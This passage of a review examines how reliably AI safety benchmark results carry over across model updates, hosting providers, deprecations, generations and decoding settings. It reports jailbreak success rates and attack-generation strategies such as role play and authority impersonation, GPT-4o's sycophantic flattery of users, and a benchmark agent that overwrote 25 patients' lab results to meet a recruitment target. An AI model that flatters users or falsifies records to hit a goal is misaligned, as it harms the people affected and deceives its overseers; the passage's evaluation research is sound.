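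The later version of the study used 500 primes and 500 other numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. But Chen and colleagues drew the non-primes at random, and more than half of the non-primes in their range are even, so the March model could have done well by spotting the even ones. On programming problems, the later version of the study supports the critics. GPT-4's June answers included extra formatting marks that stopped the code from running. With the marks removed, the share of problems solved rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

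The distinction between behaviour and ability does little to weaken the safety results, because safety benchmarks are meant to measure behaviour. If a model answers 21 dangerous questions in March and five in June, people who ask those questions plainly get less dangerous help, even if the model is still able to answer them. The distinction does rule out the stronger conclusion that the model had lost the ability to answer. In June, GPT-4 answered 31 of the questions under the AIM jailbreak and only five without it, so it could still answer at least 26 questions that it declined when asked plainly.

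The critics' complaint about the primes also applies to safety. A model that always refuses gets full marks on a test made only of harmful prompts, just as one that always answers "prime" gets full marks on a test made only of primes. In a later summary, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed sensitivity to prompts as a general problem, since a test may measure a quirk of its prompts and not a property of the model. The safety part of the study is open to that objection too, because it used one jailbreak and 100 questions.

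The two sides held similar views. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, James Zou, who co-wrote the study, said it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general. Willison (2023), a software developer who doubted that GPT-4 had declined, thought the bigger story might be OpenAI's failure to publish notes on what it had changed.

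### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI later documented such a change in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

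The update went out on April 24 and 25. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT users therefore encountered at least three configurations under the name GPT-4o in less than a week: the old model, the new model, and the new model with a changed system prompt. OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

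OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it promised to announce even subtle changes in future. It also reported that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since the model's launch in May 2024, all aimed at personality and helpfulness.

OpenAI's pre-launch safety checks did not stop the update. They focused on direct harm by malicious users, and none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy. Results from OpenAI's other automated tests generally looked good, as did those from a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. A researcher who reran an ordinary benchmark of harmful requests before and after April 25 might also have seen no change, so a stable score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the model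 is still the same.

OpenAI's own account gives no figures for how much more sycophantic the model became, and it covers only ChatGPT. Nothing in it suggests that dated GPT-4o snapshots changed in the API, the service through which programs send requests. Results from a study that used one of those snapshots are therefore less likely to have been affected than results from prompts typed into ChatGPT.

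### One open-weight model on many services

Open-weight models such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma avoid this problem only if testers run the weights themselves. Many people use these models through a hosting company, particularly when a model is too large for their own machines. The host may compress the weights to save money (quantisation), add a hidden statistical watermark to the text, or get the decoding settings wrong.

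Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024. An endpoint here is one model as served by one company, and the 31 covered four Llama models and nine companies. The researchers collected responses from each endpoint and from the weights that Meta had published, then tested whether both sets could have come from the same distribution. Their measure of distance was

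D = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)].

Here y and y′ are two responses from Meta's weights to a prompt, and z and z′ are two responses from the endpoint to the same prompt. The function k measures how many positions in two texts hold the same character. If the endpoint runs the same model in the same way, a response from the endpoint resembles one from Meta's weights as much as two responses from the same source resemble each other, so D is close to zero.

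Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed, meaning they matched neither the full-precision nor the 16-bit weights, both of which Gao and colleagues accepted as faithful. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, as did three of Amazon's four, while every endpoint from Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed. In one of the worst cases, the output of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B on one task was about as far from that of Meta's weights as the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, was. Percy Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say that no provider saw the results before publication.

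A failed test doesn't show what the provider changed, or whether the change affects safety. The researchers didn't run a safety benchmark. On a set of programming problems, endpoints that were further apart tended to differ more in accuracy, though the link was moderate (R² = 0.39). An endpoint can also pass despite having changed. In simulations with about ten responses per prompt, the test's median detection rate for deliberate changes such as quantisation was 77.4%.

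Later work found that such tests can also wrongly flag honest providers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports large distances between copies of the same model, even with a reputable provider, and attributes them to differences in the software that runs the model. According to *AgentProv* (2026), a provider's own system prompt can also cause a false positive. The cause of a difference can be hard to find. The method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) could tell two endpoints for Llama 3.3 70B apart fairly well, but they differed in both provider and numerical precision, so either could have been the reason.

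*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate honest variation from a swapped model. It measures how surprising each response is to the claimed model:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

For each token, s is how surprising the token was, H is the expected surprise under the model's predictions at that point, and σ² is the variance of that surprise. The method first adjusts one temperature for the whole batch, which corrects for most differences in settings and system prompts. It then counts the responses that are still very surprising (z above 3). Too many suggest that another model wrote some of the text.

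While preparing that experiment, the researchers fully checked 15 endpoints for Gemma 4 31B and excluded six because they used weights compressed to about 4 bits, added the provider's own system prompt or ignored the temperature the user requested. A safety tester who picked one of those six would have measured a different configuration from the one requested.

When a provider swapped in another model for 10% of 200 requests, the method caught it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. Under the same conditions, adapted versions of two older tests, one from Gao and colleagues and one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), never caught the main swaps. These comparisons come from the company that built the new method.

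*API-TAIL* was worst at detecting when a model had been swapped for its previous release, the swap that matters most for comparing generations. When Qwen3.6-27B replaced Qwen3.8-27B in 10% of requests, the detection rate ranged from zero to 69%, depending on the set-up.

A small undetected swap can only do limited damage to a safety score. If a provider sends a share ρ of requests to a substitute, the expected attack success rate is

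(1 − ρ)a + ρb,

where a is the claimed model's rate and b is the substitute's. With ρ = 0.1, a = 0.13 and b = 0.43, the result is 0.16. That could reverse a close ranking but not a wide one.

### Unofficial resellers

The uncertainty is much greater when a study buys access from an unofficial reseller. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call these resellers shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026). The services sell indirect access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service is unavailable, and don't disclose where they send the requests. The researchers examined 92 projects that used language models through an API, all from papers at two 2024 conferences, and found that 21 used at least one shadow API. A wider search found 17 such services in 187 papers, 116 of which had been accepted at peer-reviewed conferences or journals.

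Zhang and colleagues examined three of the services closely, comparing responses from 24 endpoints with stored patterns from known models. Eleven endpoints failed to match the advertised model, and three more deviated substantially. The researchers caution that this matching is probabilistic and that their findings don't extend to the other 14 services.

In the safety tests, harmfulness scores for models accessed through the resellers ranged from about 0.23 points below the official model's score to nearly twice that score. An error of that size could easily reverse the ranking of two model families, and readers can't correct for it because the resellers' scores may be too high or too low.

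### When the provider withdraws the model

A dated snapshot from the official provider avoids most of these problems until the provider shuts it off. This table gives OpenAI's shutdown dates for the GPT models in the Chen and Innodata studies and for the first GPT-5 snapshot. The lifespan is the number of full months from the date in the snapshot's name to its shutdown.

| Snapshot | Shutdown date | Lifespan in months | Study |
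|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | September 13, 2024 | 18 | Chen |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | September 13, 2024 | 15 | Chen |
| gpt-4-0314 | March 26, 2026 | 36 | Chen |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | March 26, 2026 | 26 | Innodata |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | September 28, 2026 (planned) | 34 | Innodata |
| gpt-4-0613 | October 23, 2026 (planned) | 40 | Chen |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | December 11, 2026 (planned) | 16 | – |

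The planned shutdown dates come from a copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page from the summer of 2026. A newer copy, with notices up to November 10, still lists December 11 as the shutdown date for the GPT-5 snapshot. The newer copy lists only upcoming shutdowns and no longer includes gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 or gpt-4-0613. OpenAI may therefore have shut both down on schedule, but the page doesn't confirm it. If it did, outsiders can no longer repeat any part of the Chen study or the GPT half of Innodata's.

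The summer copy of OpenAI's records is inconsistent about gpt-4-1106-preview, listing it both as shut off on March 26, 2026, and as due to shut down on October 23.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Models with "preview" in their names may get as little as two weeks' notice. But on October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave notice that several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots would shut down three months later, on January 14, 2027. The notice gives no reason. In some cases, customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity.

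Switching to the recommended replacement solves the problem only temporarily. OpenAI suggested replacing gpt-4-0125-preview with gpt-5 or gpt-4.1, but both are now due to shut down within ten months of that model's shutdown. Make had also redirected its customers' old workflows to GPT-4.1.

A company can also remove a model from one product and keep it in another. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but kept it in the API (OpenAI, 2026). The company had already withdrawn GPT-4o once, when it released GPT-5, and restored it after users complained. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed the GPT-5.1 models on March 11, again only from ChatGPT. Researchers may therefore be able to repeat a test through the API for months after ChatGPT users lose access to the model.

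Saved responses can preserve part of a study. Stanford still hosts the results of a safety test on gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, in files dated two or three days before OpenAI shut the model off. Other researchers can't ask the model new questions, but they can score its saved responses again with a new judge. They can't reuse any original judge model that has also been retired.

### What can still break with downloaded weights

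Downloaded Llama, Mistral and Gemma checkpoints have no shutdown date. Gao and colleagues could use Meta's weights as their fixed reference because anyone with a copy can generate new responses at any time. Repeating an old test can still fail for other reasons.

A developer's licence can set conditions on who may use a model's weights and who may pass them on. A research team might be allowed to keep its own copy but not to give it to a critic who wants to check the result. This matters most if the original download disappears.

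The download page is itself a hosted service, and its owner can delete it, restrict access or replace files. Deletion doesn't affect existing copies, but anyone without one has to get it from someone who does. Replacement is harder to notice. The weights usually come with smaller files that set the chat format and default decoding settings. If the developer corrects one of these, a new download can behave differently under the same name even though the weights are identical. If a study recorded only the model's name, readers can't tell which files it used.

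The software that runs the weights also changes. A new version may fail to load an old checkpoint, or may produce somewhat different text from it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found differences between copies of one model, which show that the choice of software can matter. Numerical precision seems to matter less as long as it stays high. The test by Gao and colleagues did not reliably distinguish 16-bit weights from full-precision ones, but it easily detected stronger compression.

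Someone who has the weights can investigate most of these faults, for example by installing the old software and checking whether it reproduces the original score.

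## Whether a family's safety ranking survives its next generation

An old safety ranking helps someone choose among today's models only if families tend to keep their places when developers release new generations. Several research teams have checked this by giving the same test to older and newer models.

The order of the families might carry over to the next generation even if the size of the gaps between them does not. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on one family and 60% on another. If the rates for their successors are 30% and 35%, the order is the same, but a company choosing between them has much less reason to care which it picks.

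### Four generations of Gemma

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested one instruction-tuned checkpoint from each of four Gemma generations. A program generated the attacks by altering 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, over 200 rounds. It tried six strategies, such as role play and impersonating an authority, and several ways of disguising the text. For each combination of strategy, disguise and type of harm, the program kept the most successful attack. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of these saved attacks that drew a harmful response, as judged by a small Llama model. The ASR figures here come from the November 2026 revision, which no longer counts harmless replies as successes.

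Mitra ran the program three times on each model, using a different random seed each time. The table gives the averages, along with the results for the 400 original requests, which each model received once.

| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (billions) | 7 | 9 | 12 | 31 |
| ASR, altered requests | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Standard deviation over three runs | 3.7 | 10.6 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
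| ASR, original requests | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| ASR, altered requests, cybercrime only | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| ASR, altered requests, misinformation only | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

Gemma 3 did worse than the generation before it. All three runs on Gemma 3 (32.9% to 35.2%) were higher than every run on Gemma 2 (9.7% to 30.6%) and Gemma 4 (7.5% to 14.8%). Three runs per model are too few to reach conventional statistical significance. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them put the three highest results in the same group, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per model, it would have been 2/70, or about 0.03.

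The original requests give better evidence for the rise. Gemma 3 gave harmful responses to more than twice as many of them as any other generation did. Its rate was 6 points higher than Gemma 2's on 400 requests, a difference of about three standard errors, so chance in the choice of requests is unlikely to explain it. The difference could still have arisen because the judge misclassified Gemma 3's responses due to their style.

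The kinds of harm also changed greatly between generations, which the overall rates don't show. Cybercrime was the weakest category for the first three generations, but Gemma 4 had almost no failures in it. Misinformation worsened, and a benchmark of only misinformation prompts would have ranked Gemma 4 well below Gemma 1 and Gemma 2. However, the rates for single categories are much less reliable than the overall rates. On copyright, for example, Gemma 4's rates in the three runs were 2.8%, 69.4% and 2.8%.

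Mitra's checkpoints also grew from 7 to 31 billion weights, and Google added image input with Gemma 3. Since generation, size and type of model all changed together, the study can't show which of them mattered. Gemma 4's low rate may be partly due to its size, because that checkpoint has more than twice as many weights as the Gemma 3 one. Google also released a Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights, which would have been closer in size to Gemma 4. Mitra suspects that adding image input disrupted Gemma 3's safety training, but also lists other possible causes, including a different mix of training data. Gemma 4 accepts images too, so image input doesn't necessarily make a model less safe.

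Attacks developed on one generation rarely worked on another. When Mitra replayed the attacks saved from each model against the other three, only 1.4% to 7.9% produced harmful responses. Attacks developed on Gemma 3 worked on Gemma 4 2.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for attacks developed on Gemma 4. A fixed set of attacks tuned to an old model can therefore make its successor look safer than it would be against an attacker who adapts.

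Mitra tested no other family, but Gemma's ASR varied enough between generations to change a ranking even if the other family's ASR stayed the same. A family with a constant ASR of 20% would have been slightly safer than Gemma 1, slightly less safe than Gemma 2, much safer than Gemma 3 and less safe than Gemma 4.

### Four families and their successors

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) compared families directly in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. They work at Appen, a company that sells data and evaluation services. Twenty-six people with experience of attacking language models wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Half the prompts were text only, and the other half made the same requests partly through an image.

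The team first sent the prompts to GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, Mistral's Pixtral 12B and Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus. They later sent the same prompts to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Human annotators, who didn't know which model had written each response, gave 82,256 harm ratings on a five-point scale. The table shows the ASR for the older and newer model in each family.

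| Family | All prompts | Text only | With images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% |
| GPT | 19% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% |
| Qwen | 39% → 34% | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% |
| Pixtral | 62% → 55% | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% |

The four families kept the same order in every column. A random ordering of the successors would have had a 1 in 24 chance of matching the old one. But the gaps shrank, because the two safest families got worse overall and the other two got better. The gap between Claude and Pixtral fell from 53 points to 36, and the gap between GPT and Qwen fell from 20 to 7.

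These rates come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives the same rates for the newer models but different rates for some of the older ones. For GPT-4o on text-only prompts, it gives an ASR of 4.3%, where the appendix gives 30%. GPT's text-only rate therefore rose by 22 points with GPT-5 if the main text is right, but fell by 4 if the appendix is. The appendix is more believable because the changes Ford and colleagues report for GPT, Claude, Pixtral and Qwen (+8%, +10%, −7% and −5%) match it exactly if they are percentage points. Their statistical model of the harm ratings also shows that GPT-4o was much more vulnerable to text than to images, as the appendix does.

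Seventeen annotators rated the older models' responses and twelve rated the newer models'. A stricter second panel would make every newer model look worse, so the smaller changes are hard to interpret. Stricter ratings couldn't explain the whole pattern, though, because Pixtral and Qwen improved.

Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's low rates to frequent refusals, but the estimates in their appendix suggest otherwise. For text-only prompts, they estimate the probability of a flat refusal at 0.40 for GPT-4o and 0.03 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Their estimate for GPT-5 is only 0.001, yet attacks succeeded slightly less often on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o. If the estimates are right, GPT-5 gave harmless answers to many of these prompts where GPT-4o would have refused.

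Only the GPT and Claude pairs are clearly successive generations. Pixtral Large is a bigger model than Pixtral 12B, and Qwen Omni belongs to a different product line from Qwen VL Plus.

### How much a family name predicts

The intraclass correlation (ICC) puts a number on how alike the models within a family are. It is the share of the variation in scores that lies between families:

ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within))

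The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1 when all models in a family score the same, so knowing a model's family is enough to know its score. It is 0 when the scores of two models from the same family are no more alike than those of two models from different families.

With two models from each of F families, the usual estimate takes three steps:

1. B = 2Σ(mᵢ − m)² / (F − 1), where mᵢ is the average score of family i and m is the average of all the scores.
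2. W = Σdᵢ² / 2F, where dᵢ is the difference between the two models in family i.
3. ICC = (B − W) / (B + W).

For the text-only rates in Ford and colleagues' appendix, the family averages are 0.16, 0.28, 0.32 and 0.615, and the differences within families are 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.03. The between-family mean square (B) is therefore 0.0746, the within-family mean square (W) is 0.0012, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.97. The ICC is 0.83 for the rates in the main text, which are less believable.

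The jailbreaking scores that Nadeau and colleagues published for Innodata in 2024 give a very different result. B is 0.0652 and W is 0.0863, so the ICC is −0.14. A true share can't be negative, so a negative estimate means the data show no family effect. The gap between the two Mistral versions contributes most of the variation within families, but the ICC is still −0.10 without that pair.

Four families are far too few to estimate these values precisely. If scores are normally distributed, as is usually assumed, the 95% interval is 0.73 to nearly 1 for the estimate of 0.97, 0.03 to 0.99 for the estimate of 0.83, and −0.86 to 0.84 for the Innodata scores. The Innodata result is therefore compatible with either a strong family effect or none.

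The Innodata figure also doesn't isolate change over time, because only the Mistral and GPT pairs contain an older and a newer model. The models in the other two pairs differ in size.

A family can also score consistently on one kind of safety test but not on another. On Innodata's five single-turn toxicity tests, the average scores of the same eight models have an ICC of 0.77.

An ICC can also be low even when the ranking holds perfectly. Suppose four families have ASRs of 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and each successor's ASR is 30 points lower. The order and the gaps stay the same, but the ICC is −0.15 because the formula counts the shared improvement as variation within families. A study of successive generations should therefore report the order of the families alongside the ICC.

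### Nine product lines under pressure

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger set of pairs. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a command line. Each of the 40 scenarios gives the agent a performance target that conflicts with a legal, ethical or safety rule. In one, the agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 patients in the database qualify. One model, MiniMax-M2.7, overwrote the other 25 patients' lab results so that they would pass the screening.

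Every scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to meet the target and one that only mentions it. That makes 80 runs per model, minus a few that failed for technical reasons. Four language models judged each run on a scale from 0 to 5, and a median score of 3 or more counted as misconduct. No judge scored its own runs.

| Product line | Older → newer model | Misconduct rate | Change in points |
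|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.5 → 4.7 | 1.3% → 0.0% | −1.3 |
| GPT | 5.1 → 5.5 | 6.3% → 21.2% | +14.9 |
| GLM | 4.6 → 5.1 | 30.4% → 25.0% | −5.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 → 2.6 | 32.5% → 33.8% | +1.2 |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max → 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% → 28.8% | −6.7 |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B → 3.6-27B | 39.2% → 43.8% | +4.5 |
| Grok | 4.1 → 4.20 | 40.0% → 62.8% | +22.8 |
| MiniMax M | 2 → 2.7 | 42.5% → 35.9% | −6.6 |
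| Gemini Pro | 3.0 → 3.1 | 55.6% → 43.8% | −11.8 |

The misconduct rate fell in five lines and rose in four, and the average across all nine rose only from 31.5% to 32.8%. Only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than sampling error. Average severity fell clearly for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro, so their newer models may have done less harm, even though the drops in their misconduct rates could be chance.

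The ICC for these nine pairs is 0.81, with a 95% interval from 0.40 to 0.95. The order also held up well. Of the 36 possible comparisons between two of the nine product lines, 31 came out the same way for the newer models, four reversed and one became a tie. In all 17 comparisons where the older models were more than 20 points apart, the safer line stayed ahead. Three of the four reversals involved gaps of less than 4 points. In the fourth, Grok went from 16 points below Gemini Pro to 19 points above it.

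A gap can nearly disappear without any change in rank. GPT was second and GLM third both times, but GPT's lead fell from 24 points to 4. Across the whole group, however, the gap between the lowest and highest rates grew from 54 points to 63, so the shrinking gaps that Ford and colleagues found are not a general rule.

These figures also suggest roughly how large a lead must be to survive an update. The typical change within a product line was 10.7 points (root mean square). If two lines each change by that much independently, the gap between them typically changes by about 15 points. A 5-point lead is therefore almost useless for predicting which line will be safer after an update, while a 30-point lead is fairly secure.

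Most of these updates were small. Judging by the version numbers, only the GLM line moved to a new major generation, and larger updates might change the results more. Li and colleagues also ran each version of a scenario only once per model. The two Qwen lines moved in opposite directions, which could be chance. If the difference was real, even a statement about one family's latest update would depend on model size.

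### Release date and size in 72 models

Family averages can differ simply because some families in a study are older or smaller than others. Nakao and Takemoto (2026) tested enough models to examine this in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They asked 72 models to control a simulated robot in a hospital room and gave each one 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm. GPT-5.4 judged whether each response violated the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

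Average violation rates ranged from 13.5% for Claude to 80.7% for Llama, with Gemini at 28.0%, GPT at 36.9%, Qwen at 63.4% and Gemma at 64.4%. Newer models also tended to violate the principles less often, with a rank correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate. This makes differences between families hard to separate from differences in release date. For example, a GPT-3.5 snapshot from January 2024 had a violation rate of 93.3%, far above the GPT average.

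Nakao and Takemoto then fitted a regression that included size, release date and family to data from 45 open-weight models in four families. Being released one standard deviation later was associated with a violation rate 13 points lower, and being one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale) with a rate about 10 points lower. After accounting for both, the ICC for family was below 0.001. Llama's high average violation rate fits this explanation, because the study's Llama models came from the 3, 3.1 and 3.2 series, which Meta launched in 2024, whereas its Qwen and Gemma models included generations released in 2026.

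This result is strong evidence against treating a family's raw average as a lasting trait, but it doesn't prove that family makes no difference. Nakao and Takemoto call the result suggestive because it rests on only four families. They also left out hosted models because developers don't usually publish those models' sizes. The low averages for Claude and Gemini could therefore reflect their developers' methods, the recent release dates of the models tested, or both.

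If larger open-weight models are generally safer, the growth from 12 to 31 billion weights could account for some of the improvement that Mitra found in Gemma 4. But a size effect would make Gemma 3's result harder to explain, because that checkpoint was larger than the two before it and did worse than both.

A newer version can also lower its violation rate by refusing more requests overall, including harmless ones. To measure over-refusal, Nakao and Takemoto wrote a harmless counterpart for each instruction. Across all 72 models, over-refusal had almost no relation to the violation rate. But within both the Claude and Gemini families, with seven models each, the versions with fewer violations refused more harmless instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of the harmless instructions.

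### Families that start level and separate

The studies so far measure whether a model does something harmful, whereas *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model writes secure code when nobody mentions security. The study tested 32 models from seven families, covering three successive releases of each family's main model and, where one existed, a smaller version. Each model attempted each of 119 programming tasks 100 times. One test checked whether the code worked, and another attacked it to see whether it was secure.

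The main measure is the share of programs that work but fail the security test. For the latest main models, this share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two releases earlier, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were both at about 30%. OpenAI and Google would therefore have ranked about equal in 2024, but by 2026 OpenAI had the lowest rate and Google the highest.

A different summary of the same data is much more favorable to Google. The share of programs that were both working and secure rose from about 38% with Gemini 1.5 Pro to 66% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the largest gain of any family. The share of all working programs rose from 69% to 94%, so far more code could fail the security test, but the share of working yet insecure programs stayed nearly the same.

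All seven families improved on at least one form of the main measure, though not steadily. OpenAI's rate fell to about 10% with GPT-5 before rising to 13%. Some weaknesses also returned in later models. A flaw that lets an attacker run their own code had almost disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro but came back in Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's latest smaller model, was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses the researchers examined closely. Two other weaknesses were nearly universal in almost every model, regardless of family.

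Santos de Moura and colleagues reused GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 results from earlier work. Those models don't reason before answering, but their successors do, so the comparison mixes the effect of a new generation with the effect of reasoning. Models can improve without reasoning, though, since the DeepSeek models didn't reason in these tests and the share of their programs that worked but were insecure still fell by 9 percentage points.

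Earlier studies they review had similar results. Cannavale and colleagues tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama on the same programming tasks, and found that the share fell for GPT and Claude but not for Llama. Liu and colleagues found that updates to GPT, Llama and Qwen didn't consistently make the models more resistant to attacks.

### Stable habits or a new model each time?

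A developer's models can be expected to resemble each other because a company usually keeps much of its staff, content rules and safety training data from one release to the next. The best evidence for this is Claude, which had the lowest rate in the three studies by Ford, Li, and Nakao and their respective co-authors. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents, and Claude again did best. Both Claude models had average attack success rates below 10%, while several other models were above 70%. The four studies used different tasks and judges and covered several generations of Claude, so these results are unlikely to be due to luck.

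The argument for treating each release as new is that developers can change a lot at once. They may use new training data, a different architecture or a different balance between caution and helpfulness, and any of these can undo earlier safety work. Gemma 3, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 all did worse than their predecessors on the same test. Jia and colleagues tested two versions of only two families, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek, and found that both improved, but Gemini Flash improved much more. They describe their results as a snapshot of particular versions, not a permanent ranking.

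Llama's results show that a family name can be a poor guide to how a model will rank on safety. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest attack success rate in the test by Jia and colleagues, at more than 80%, and Llama models had the highest average in the robot study. Yet Llama 4 Maverick had the second-lowest misconduct rate of the 12 current models that Li and colleagues tested, at 16.2%. Its average severity score was the third highest, so its ranking even within that study depends on the measure. The tests are too different to show that Llama 4 is safer than Llama 3.

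On balance, the evidence suggests that safety rankings partly persist. The safest and least safe families usually stay in those positions for at least one more release, and leads of more than about 20 points have mostly survived, but families in the middle change places easily. Which family is ahead is more dependable than the size of its lead, and neither is likely to hold if the newer models are given a different kind of test.

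None of these studies follows all four families that Innodata compared. Innodata's published jailbreaking scores for Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma were within 5 points of each other, about half the typical change from a single update in the study by Li and colleagues. Even if that ranking was right in 2024, it would provide almost no evidence about which of the three families is safest now.

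## Decoding settings and run-to-run variation

A safety score can change even if the developer doesn't change the model. Language models usually select each token partly at random, so the same checkpoint can refuse a request in one run and comply in the next. The tester's decoding settings control how random this selection is. Gaps as small as those between Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma in Innodata's published jailbreaking scores may therefore come from the settings or from chance.

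### How probabilities become text

At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature. A low temperature stretches the gaps between the logits, so the most probable token gets almost all of the probability. A high temperature shrinks the gaps and makes unlikely tokens more probable. The formula doesn't work at T = 0, so software always picks the most probable token at that setting, which is called greedy decoding.

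Suppose a response to a harmful request can begin with only three tokens. "Sorry" leads to a refusal, while "Sure" and "Here" lead to a harmful answer. For request A, the model gives these tokens logits of 4, 2 and 1, so it leans towards refusing. For request B, the logits are 2, 3 and 1, so it leans towards answering.

| Temperature | Chance of refusing A | Chance of refusing B | Average attack success rate |
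|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 12% | 45% |
| 1 | 84% | 24% | 46% |
| 2 | 63% | 31% | 53% |

Raising the temperature makes the model less likely to refuse A and more likely to refuse B. The two effects largely cancel, so the average attack success rate changes by only a few points, while the chance of refusal for each request changes a lot. The same tendency applies to real responses, although they involve hundreds of such choices and a model can begin with a refusal and still go on to answer.

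Two other common settings remove unlikely tokens before the model selects one. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches p and removes the rest, as AWS's *Request and Response*, a guide to running Claude on Amazon's cloud service, explains. Both settings then scale up the remaining probabilities to total 1.

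At temperature 1, the three tokens for request A have probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. A top-p of 0.9 keeps "Sorry" and "Sure", and the chance of a refusal rises to 88%. A top-p of 0.8 keeps only "Sorry", so the model always refuses.

Providers sometimes change these settings for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025), the company lowered the default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all its models to improve answers and reduce tool-use errors. Two studies that both used Claude "with default settings" could therefore have used different ones. The change would barely affect an average score, because it removes only tokens from the last 1% of the probability. It could matter more when a tester samples many responses to each prompt to look for a single failure. If the model gave one refusal token a 99.5% probability and a harmful opening the other 0.5%, the harmful opening would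 appear at least once in 50 responses about 22% of the time under the old default and never under the new one.

### The average can hide what temperature does

Earlier work had suggested that some decoding settings make models much more likely to answer harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, using 100 harmful requests from the public MaliciousInstruct set. They tried 49 combinations of temperature, top-k and top-p, and sampled 49 responses to each request under each combination. They then added two higher temperatures, 1.5 and 2.0, for a total of about 250,000 responses per model.

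The one-shot success rate is the chance that a single response counts as a successful attack, averaged over the requests. For the 13B model, it stayed at around 20% under nearly every combination of settings and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures. The 7B model's rate rose more clearly with temperature. The measured gap between these two Llama 2 models would therefore depend somewhat on the temperature, even though they belong to the same generation.

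Although the average was stable, the success probabilities of individual requests changed a lot with temperature. At low temperatures, most were close to 0 or 1. At higher temperatures they spread out, as many requests became less likely to succeed and others that had almost never succeeded began to succeed occasionally. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same pattern with the 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had assembled.

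### Counting the worst of many responses

Some studies draw many responses to each prompt and count the prompt as a success for the attacker if any response is harmful. If each response has a probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

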